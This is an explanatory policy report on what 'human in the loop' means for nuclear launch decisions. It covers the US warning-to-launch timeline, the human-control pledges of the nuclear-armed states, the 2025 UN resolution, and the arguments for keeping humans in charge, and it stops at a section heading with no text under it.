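# What "human in the loop" means for nuclear launch decisions

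## Who decides what between a missile warning and a launch order

Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when it cannot act until a person authorises the action. In nuclear policy, the term has become shorthand for a promise that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this promise in varying words.

The promise that a human will decide is less clear than it sounds, because a launch order comes at the end of a long chain of work. First, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, and officers work out who is attacking and what the missiles will hit. The leader then chooses from a list of strikes that planners wrote, often years earlier. "A human decides" may refer only to that final choice or also to every judgment that shaped it. A government could hand most of the earlier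 work to software and still truthfully say that a human makes the decision.

Final authority is the power to give or withhold the order to use nuclear weapons. Upstream judgment is the human judgment used before that order, in warning, assessment, planning and writing options. Most public detail about how the two relate concerns the United States.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, a human is in the loop when weapons "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The fact sheet attributes this wording to a 2012 US Department of Defense definition. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person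 can stop it, and out of the loop when no person can intervene.

The U.S. Department of Defense's own rules mostly avoid the phrase "human in the loop". Its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The policy magazine Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) counts one mention of a human in the loop in all of Pentagon strategy and policy, and that mention concerns nuclear weapons. If that count is right, the 2012 directive describes a class of weapon to which commentators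 later added the loop label.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a pilot who finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires an air-to-air missile. The missile then flies to the area, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out how to hit it. A human is in the loop if it is drawn around the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it is drawn around the missile's final approach. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests dropping the loop language for autonomous weapons, since it falsely implies continuous human oversight.

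Whether a nuclear command system has a human in the loop depends on which part of the process the loop covers. Any system that waits for a presidential order qualifies if the loop covers the president's decision. If it covers the warning centre's work, the system qualifies only if a person there can question an alert before it goes up the chain of command.

### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, equipment and links used to do this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, sets out five functions that US doctrine assigns to the system.

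Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation about whether to use nuclear weapons. Force direction means carrying out a decision, including a decision to end an operation or disable weapons. The list dates back to at least 2007, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* named the same five.

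The president sets the guidance for planning, takes part in decision-making, and gives the order that starts force direction. Other people do nearly all the rest, using a great deal of equipment. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and many sensors and networks outside NC3 feed into them or could.

### The fastest case, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for a US response to incoming Russian missiles. The times are not official figures but estimates by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile crew officer and long-standing critic of the alert posture. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives similar times but cites Blair for several of them, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

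Infra-red satellites detect a missile about one minute after launch by its hot plume, while it is still under power. The data go at once to several command centres, chiefly the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear operations; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection.

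By minute four, the early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is under way. This begins the attack assessment, the judgment of whether the warning is real, who is attacking, with what weapons and against what targets. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a U.S. Department of Defense handbook chapter, divides the work into surveillance, correlation of the data with intelligence, warning, and assessment. For an attack on North America, the assessment combines sensor information with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether that information is valid.

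If confidence is medium or high, the next five minutes go to notifying the president and getting advisers onto an emergency conference call. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that such a call builds from the bottom up, with more senior people joining at each step. But in a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair writes that some advisers have failed to join in time during exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

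Between minutes nine and ten, the STRATCOM commander takes about sixty seconds to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and to make a recommendation. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen. The handbook calls for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infra-red satellites and radar, but on Blair's timetable the president hears the strike options before the radars have supplied the second. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, treats this double check as a condition for assessing a signal as a viable threat. The accounts are compatible if the call starts on satellite data and the assessment becomes more certain during the call. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under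 such pressure may order a launch before the ground systems can report.

Between minutes ten and seventeen, the president hears updates, deliberates, may consult others, and decides. The president chooses from a menu of strike plans that planners have prepared in advance. A military aide carries the menu in a "black book" inside the briefcase known as the football. The president can also choose to do nothing and wait. Blair's seven minutes are consistent with a Congressional Research Service primer, which reports that some analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

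Authentication takes about half a minute. The president tells the Pentagon command centre which option to carry out, and the centre asks for a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code only confirms that the speaker is the president and does not unlock any weapon.

Between minutes eighteen and twenty, the centre sends out the decision as an encrypted order, the Emergency Action Message. Knight-Boyle describes a message of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, launch time, authentication codes and weapon unlock codes. She thinks one minute could be enough for this step. Crews then check the message against codes in their safes, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals by minute twenty-two. The land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and nobody can recall them. Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory between minutes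 twenty-seven and thirty. Submarines start firing at about minute thirty-five.

So the president receives a briefing only after other people have spent nine minutes making judgments, and then has perhaps seven minutes to weigh it. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave less time. The Congressional Research Service puts its flight time at about half the 30 minutes a missile from Russian territory would take, so on Blair's timetable the first warheads could land while the president was still deliberating.

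The table gives the stages and Blair's times for them. Its last column lists what software could do, whether or not any state uses it that way.

| Stage and minute | Question a person answers | Who answers it | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (1) | Is this signal a missile launch? | Sensor operators and warning crews | Pick out the plume, classify the missile, discard signals that look like noise |
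| Assessment (by 4; radar data 10–15) | Is the attack real, who launched it, with what, against what? | Warning teams and the NORAD commander | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data, predict impact points, give a confidence score |
| Conference call (4–9) | Does the president need to know now? | Senior officers at the Pentagon, NORAD and STRATCOM; the defense secretary if available | Raise the alert, connect participants, draft a summary |
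| Briefing (9–10) | What should the president hear, and which option is best? | STRATCOM commander | Rank options, estimate casualties, choose what appears on a display |
| Choice (10–17) | Strike, wait or do something else? | The president | Recommend an option, forecast the enemy's reply |
| Authentication (17–17.5) | Is this the president? | Officers in the command centre | Compare codes |
| Transmission (18–20) | Does the message match the decision? | Officers in the command centre | Format, encrypt and send the order |
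| Execution (20–27) | Is the order genuine, and do we carry it out? | Launch crews | Check codes, load targets, release missiles |

Some automation is ordinary practice. In Blair's account, computers update the predicted impact areas, and the handbook mentions automated displays of missile events, which staff confirm by voice with the sensor sites. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support system for the president and senior advisers, software that informs or recommends but does not act. But Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain.

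The president's final decision is one of the eight stages. If software decided the four stages before it, the president could still refuse to order a launch, but would be relying on an assessment that no person had checked.

### Sole authority and launch on warning

In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch, an arrangement called sole authority. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality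 to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Sole authority does not determine who establishes the facts on which the president bases the decision.

Launch on warning is the option to fire after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Officials often call it "launch under attack", which the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis describes in the same terms. The option exists because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, whereas submarines at sea are very hard to find. Analysts disagree about how strongly it pushes a president towards launching. Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former defense secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina, who consider US policy "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues reply, in effect, that a launch is possible but never the default, and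 that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. They expect strong pressure only if a huge attack on US nuclear forces seemed likely to succeed. This fairly corrects the idea that the response is automatic, but it depends heavily on the attack assessment, because a president can reasonably wait out a small attack only if someone has correctly established within minutes that it is small.

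### When there are days instead of minutes

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than Blair's timeline. Chambers and colleagues distinguish cases that leave "a limited number of minutes" from those that leave hours or a few days, and Shanahan allows for weeks. A regional war might escalate slowly, or an adversary might use one weapon against an ally. The president might also consider using nuclear weapons first, which US policy has never ruled out. In Senate testimony, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. In the latter case, no incoming missile sets a deadline, and Kehler would expect the command centre to first ask what was going on and convene advisers.

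With more time, the stages no longer follow a fixed order. Chambers and colleagues describe officials moving back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses. Officials revise the options as they understand events better, and new options lead them to ask more questions about events. Committees of the National Security Council can meet, and STRATCOM can adapt an existing plan or write a small new one, which lawyers then review. The president may also consult allies.

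All this leaves more room for upstream judgment, but slow crises still pose a problem of human control. A slow decision draws on far more material, including intelligence reports, the progress of conventional fighting and readings of the other side's intentions. Shanahan worries that AI tools outside the nuclear system will shape much of this material without its users knowing. An analyst might use a language model to summarize something unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the summary might then pass through several reports into a nuclear planning meeting. The extra days help only if someone spends part of them checking where the information came from. A launch-on-warning decision leaves almost no time for such checks, but it involves fewer sources, and crews have rehearsed with them.

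### Other nuclear-armed states

Elsewhere, the public record mostly concerns who may give the order. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* concludes that authority appears to rest with a single leader in practically every nuclear-armed state. In France, the president alone can order a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister decides.

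Russia may require more than one person to order a launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a system designed to stop any one person from launching alone, although it is unclear whether all three must take part. For China, the organisation relies on a 2004 military text, which suggests that authority lies with the Central Military Commission or perhaps only with its chair, the country's president. Later reforms may have changed this.

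India and Pakistan each have a national command authority for nuclear decisions. Blair told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that India's prime minister has his own nuclear "suitcase", with dedicated satellite channels. In all of these countries, outsiders know far less about who assesses a warning, how many people must agree that it is real, and how much of this work machines already do.

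## What governments have promised about human control

Seven states have promised human control over nuclear weapons, each in a sentence or two. Some of these pledges cover only the order to use the weapons, while others also cover the warning, assessment and advice that come before it. The Arms Control Association has collected the wording of the pledges and lists none by Israel or North Korea.

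Almost all the pledges are political statements, which a government can change when it likes. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the pledges have no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms.

### Pledges that reach beyond the order

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest detailed promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers what follows the leader's decision, such as sending the order and launching the missiles. "Informing" covers what comes before it, including upstream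 judgment. The three governments did not state in this sentence that a human makes the decision, but they seem to have taken that for granted.

The three governments described this as long-standing policy. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The promise therefore applies to any machine, old or new. In the same list, the governments committed to a process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the seven minutes that a US president has in Blair's timetable.

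In October 2022 the Biden administration used similar words in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. "In the loop" requires a person's authorisation, so it is more exact than the joint paper's "involvement", which could mean almost anything. But the review named only the decisions to start and to stop, not the choices a president might face in the middle of a nuclear war.

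Two former US officials discuss where the sentence came from in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on emerging technology at the White House, recalls proposing in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because those officials had more pressing matters. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where McGuire had also worked. In 2021 the commission had recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That wording covers only authorisation, so the administration promised more than the commission had asked for.

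McGuire's view remains close to the commission's. He considers "no AI in NC3" a serious misreading of the policy, because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. He places the limit at the president's decision. If other officials who worked on the review shared that view, they may never have meant "informing" to restrict much.

In 2023, the US State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of good practices for governments to endorse. According to Shanahan, the original draft included the "informing and executing" clause almost word for word. The final version omits the clause and does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear command. Shanahan gives no reason for the deletion. The clause reappeared a year later in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of a summit in South Korea on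 responsible military AI. The Arms Control Association names the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the states that endorsed the blueprint.

The Trump administration renewed the US promise in May 2026, in its national report to that year's NPT review conference. It committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2022 sentence also began with "in all cases" when Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, read it out to ChinaTalk.

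The substantive change is that the administration dropped the words "all actions critical to". The 2022 promise applied to each critical action, while the 2026 version applied to informing and executing as a whole. This could make the promise stricter, because it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also make it looser, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough to satisfy it.

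Russia's report to the same conference may also cover steps before the launch decision. In an unofficial translation, it states that Russia ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest leaders. That wording is broad enough to include warning and planning. But Russia named no particular task that a person must do, and people could play a decisive role even if machines did most of the tasks.

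### Pledges that cover only the order

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi calls this statement much simpler and less expansive than the American one. He would not call it an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence after the meeting. The statement covers only the decision, not the steps leading up to it, so the United States had promised more on its own and with its allies than it did jointly with China.

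In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The statement does not cover the information a leader receives, and a leader can bear full responsibility for a decision even when a machine has supplied all the reasons for it.

The US Congress made a narrower promise than the administration, but put it into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". "Positive" means that a person has to act for the launch to go ahead, which excludes a system that launches unless somebody stops it. But the clause applies only after the president has decided, so an administration could drop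 its promise to keep humans involved in informing that decision without contradicting section 1638.

Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise applies regardless of any use of AI in Britain's "strategic systems", so it does not rule out such use. A prime minister who takes the final decision would satisfy it, but the joint paper that Britain submitted weeks later requires more.

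India stated its position on human control in two ways in 2026. In February, its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which could include decisions to move weapons or raise their alert level. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October the member of parliament Manish Tewari, speaking for India at a UN committee, endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". Tewari's wording is narrower because it refers only to the decision to use the weapons, but two speeches by different people are weak evidence of a change in policy.

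Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means control that is real and not only formal. Pakistan says other states have made this commitment, but the American, British and French pledges do not contain the word "meaningful".

In comments on a December 2024 General Assembly resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" and held that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed writing the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a list of technical qualities including reliability and explainability. It argued that international law does not clearly define these terms.

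Russia's objection that international law does not define "meaningful human control" is reasonable, because two governments could endorse the phrase and then build very different systems. But international law also does not define "decisive role", a phrase Russia uses about its own weapons. Applied consistently, the objection would count against nearly every pledge any nuclear-armed state has made. States could also negotiate a definition.

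### The General Assembly's resolution and the votes against it

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. When introducing the draft, Mexico's delegate stressed that it created no new mechanism or process and had no budgetary implications (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

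The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

That accounts for six of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving China, India and Pakistan. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that all nuclear weapons states either abstained or voted against. China must have abstained, and so must India and Pakistan if the commentary counts states outside the NPT.

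The UN General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This covers more than the Biden-Xi statement, which concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control, including an assurance that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invited governments to report voluntarily on how they carry this out, without prejudice to national security.

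Publishing such a policy would require a government to explain what its promise means in practice. But "oversight" is a loose term that a human on the loop might satisfy. General Assembly resolutions also do not bind states, even when the Assembly uses the word "demands".

In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their promise to maintain human control over informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons.

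Their complaint has some basis. The Assembly welcomed AI for verifying disarmament and said that such uses should be "fully explored", but it said nothing in favour of AI for better warning or safer weapons. But the complaint is about the balance of the preamble, and it does not explain why the three governments would find the demand for human control hard to accept, since it resembles what they had already promised.

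The United States gave a fuller explanation of its vote against a separate, general resolution on military AI. Klare quotes its delegation as fearing "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. France and Britain did not vote against that resolution, so this concern probably does not explain their votes on the nuclear one.

Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the nuclear resolution but had a different reservation. It insisted that a demand for human control did not give anyone permission to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

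Governments did not settle the matter in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the American, Russian and French reports to it remain separate national statements. The UN General Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for its autumn 2026 session, but this did not commit it to adopting a second resolution.

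In that session's debate, the United States argued that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules looked ahead to the next summit on responsible military AI, due in Nairobi in April 2027. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that legislation was also failing to keep pace.

### What "informing" might require

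*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. It adds that each country has its own understanding of human control, so one government may mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop.

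"Informing" could set a low or a high standard. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data into a warning of an attack. On the loosest reading, a person only has to pass the warning on. The STRATCOM commander could meet that standard by reading the software's summary to the president, even if nobody had checked it.

A stricter reading would require an officer to approve the warning before it goes further. This fits the engineer's idea of a human in the loop, but the officer might approve the warning in seconds with no way to check it. The strictest reading would require officers to reach their own judgment from the underlying evidence, using the software only as an aid. Of these readings, only the strictest would do much to limit the role of software in attack assessment.

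"Critical" is just as unclear. A radar track of an incoming missile is obviously critical to the decision. But in Shanahan's example of an unrelated AI summary that ends up in nuclear planning, nobody could have known the summary was critical when the analyst asked for it. He suggests that US leaders should at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Officials would then know that the summary needed checking, although disclosure would not give anyone control over it.

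No state has defined "control", and governments have not explained why, but secrecy is probably one reason. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that putting the statements into practice would require understanding how each country is building AI into its military, which is "a well-kept secret". An adversary would also learn something about how the command system works from a list of the actions that people must control.

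Armed forces also want to use the technology. Su and colleagues expect states to keep favouring deeper integration because it may give them a strategic advantage, and a precise definition might restrict systems they later want. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

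A year later the command's head described AI as "integral" to its mission, as a way to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark shows that the command responsible for briefing the president relies on AI to interpret data, though not that AI writes attack assessments. A strict definition of "informing" could therefore affect work already under way.

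States also organise nuclear command differently. According to Su and colleagues, the term NC3 in China refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while in the United States it also covers planning and decision-making. Governments would have to agree on which activities they mean before they could agree on which ones inform a decision. Kimball reports that nuclear-weapon states have held no sustained discussions on putting the principle into practice.

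### Testing the pledges on three imagined systems

Three imagined systems show how much the wording matters. The first detects an attack and launches missiles by itself. The second writes the warning assessment, including its level of confidence, and sends it to the leader's screen without any officer checking it. The third ranks the available strike options and shows the leader the ranking, also unchecked. With the second and third systems, the leader still decides and people carry out the order.

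| Pledge | Launches by itself | Writes the assessment | Ranks the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper (2022); Blueprint for Action (2024) | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it if the ranking is "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it if the ranking is "critical" |
| US report to the NPT conference (2026) | Breaks it | Unclear: other people also inform the president | Unclear, for the same reason |
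| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | Breaks it | Does not break it | Does not break it |
| Section 1638 (fiscal 2025) | Breaks it | Does not break it | Does not break it |
| British AI strategy (2022) | Breaks it | Does not break it | Does not break it |
| Chinese white paper (2025) | Breaks it | Does not break it | Does not break it |
| Indian statement (October 2026) | Breaks it | Does not break it | Does not break it |
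| Pakistani statement | Breaks it | Unclear: depends on "meaningful" | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Russian report (2026) | Breaks it | Unclear: depends on "decisive role" | Unclear, for the same reason |

A system that launches by itself would break every pledge of human control, but a government could still try to argue otherwise. A leader might switch the system on during a crisis and leave it to launch if it detected nuclear explosions. The government could then claim that the leader made the decision by switching it on. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, raised a similar question, since its purpose was to make retaliation possible even if the leadership had been killed.

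The Biden-Xi statement does not clearly exclude a weapon that no living politician can stop. Section 1638 excludes such a weapon if no person takes part in carrying out the launch. The British promise of political control "at all times" is also hard to reconcile with it.

The American promise is also weak on strikes that follow the first. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision, but expects leaders to delegate later ones and thinks AI might make some decisions to use further nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attacking their targets without separate approval. He notes that no US nuclear delivery system works this way today. The promise covers decisions to "initiate" and to "terminate" nuclear use, and a second or third strike may count as neither. Its phrase "in all cases" favours the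 stricter interpretation, that a human must decide on later strikes too, but McGuire, who helped bring the promise about, interprets it more loosely.

The pledges differ most clearly over the system that writes the assessment. Suppose it wrongly reports, with high confidence, that two hundred missiles are on their way. If the leader believes the report and orders a launch, the United States and China would both have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human controlled the decision. The same launch would break the commitment in the joint paper of 2022, because no person controlled the writing of the assessment, an action critical to informing the decision.

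Adding an officer who must press a button to approve the assessment would make the system comply with the joint paper if the paper requires only approval. The system would still be in breach if the paper requires officers to judge the evidence for themselves, and the false warning would be the same under either interpretation.

The ranking system is harder to judge. A leader with a few minutes to choose may well take the top option, so the ranking matters. But Vaddi mentions AI recommendations as a possible benefit, for example to point out targets that other weapons have already destroyed, and he does not describe them as a breach of the US promise. The US could also have the STRATCOM commander look at the ranking and present the top option as a personal recommendation. The president would then have advice from a human, as the pledge requires, but might never learn that software had chosen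 the option.

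## Why a human should make the decision

Whether it matters that software chose the president's option depends on why a human should decide, which the pledges mostly don't explain. Scholars and officials have given several reasons, and each implies a role for people at a different point between the sensor and the weapon, so an arrangement that satisfies one reason may do nothing for another.

### Catching a machine's mistakes

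The most practical reason is that people can catch errors. This argument assumes three things: warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening; people notice some of these errors because they have information the system lacks; and a person who notices in time can stop a launch.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends leaving the launch decision to a human in *Salvific User Error* (2026), an article in the journal Survival that the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised. He cites a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, with 99.9 per cent certainty, that Soviet missiles were on their way. The new radar had picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. The station corrected the report before NORAD told the president. Orlando also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning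 of American missiles to be false.

Both corrections came from people close to the sensors. To catch errors, a state therefore needs people in the warning and assessment stages, and they need information that does not come from the system they are checking. Suppose, for illustration, that software reports a false attack once in a thousand days and that an officer accepts one false report in ten. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, a false report gets through once in ten thousand days. If the officer sees only the software's summary, almost every false report will look convincing, so the rate will stay close to once in a thousand days, and a president who reads the same summary will do little to lower it.

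The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. Its output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. People were involved throughout, but they had the same bias as the program, so neither could correct the other.

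Newer AI's reasoning is also harder to check. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) contrasts rules-based systems, which follow the same steps every time, with neural networks, which recognise patterns in data. An engineer can rerun a rules-based system and get the same answer, but a neural network may give a different one, and it is difficult to understand how it reached its decision. An officer who cannot follow the reasoning has to compare the conclusion with other evidence.

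The need to catch errors is a reason to involve a human, but not necessarily to have a human give the launch order. An officer in the warning centre with the power to stop a false alarm might catch more errors than a president could. This reason also holds only as long as people notice things that machines miss.

### Having someone to answer for it

A second argument is that someone must be able to explain the decision to launch afterward and take the blame or punishment if it was wrong. A machine can do neither, so a person must decide. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear forces, wrote in 2021 that nuclear use requires "accountable humans" to make "the moral and ethical calculus" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz).

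The president's signature on the order may be enough to make someone answerable for a launch, because everyone then knows whose decision it was, even if software wrote the assessment and chose the option. Answerability may not even require a human in the loop, because a leader who switches on an automatic system can answer for that choice.

A more demanding version of this argument starts from the ordinary view that people deserve less blame for acting on false information they had no chance to check. On that view, a president who approves a launch in six minutes based on an unchecked assessment mostly takes the blame for a mistake made by someone else or by a machine. The president would need time and usable information to be properly responsible. A large nuclear war could also destroy the courts and legislatures that would hold the leader to account. Accountability would then matter mainly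 before the decision, by making leaders more careful.

### What the law requires someone to judge

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and that any use of nuclear weapons must also comply with the law of armed conflict. That law requires states to distinguish between civilians and military targets and forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The court found, by seven votes to seven with its president's casting vote, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It could not say definitively whether this was also true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

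The opinion does not bind states, and the court did not consider whether a machine could apply these rules. The legal argument for a human therefore also needs the premise that necessity and proportionality depend on circumstances nobody can fully specify in advance. Software can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but someone still has to judge whether that number is excessive and whether the enemy's attack threatens the state's survival. Officials would also have to defend those judgments to other states.

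If this is right, the law requires people at several stages. Someone must establish that an attack is under way and who launched it, because a strike on the wrong country is not self-defence. Planners and lawyers must examine the targets when they write the options. Whoever gives the order must then judge whether the strike is necessary at that moment, because a lawyer who approved a military target years earlier could not have known that hitting it would be necessary.

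### Moral agency and political legitimacy

The moral argument is that nobody may kill so many people without weighing what it means for them, and that a machine cannot do this weighing. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's observation that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Orlando argues that AI lacks moral restraint and an intuitive grasp of consequences, whereas human doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable.

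This argument requires a human to choose between the options and to understand what each one would do. Even a president who freely picks "option two" without knowing that it would destroy several cities has not weighed the consequences.

It is fair to object that the victims are no better off because a human killed them, and that a president with seven minutes to decide may do very little weighing. Having a moral agent decide matters in practice because a person may refuse, so the argument is strongest where refusal is a real possibility.

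Political legitimacy is another reason for a human to decide. A decision that could destroy a country should belong to whoever holds authority under its political system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that the use of nuclear weapons "will always come down to decisions of politics and war". The article offers this as a reason to expect that states will not hand the launch decision to AI, but the same point also helps explain why they should not.

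The argument from legitimacy requires a particular human to make the decision. An officer in the warning centre may be wiser than the president but has no mandate to decide on war. But leaders often authorise actions in advance, so the argument does not clearly rule out having a machine carry out a response that a president approved months earlier. It also gives weaker support to a dictator's sole authority to launch, since a dictator has no mandate from voters.

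### Someone who can change course

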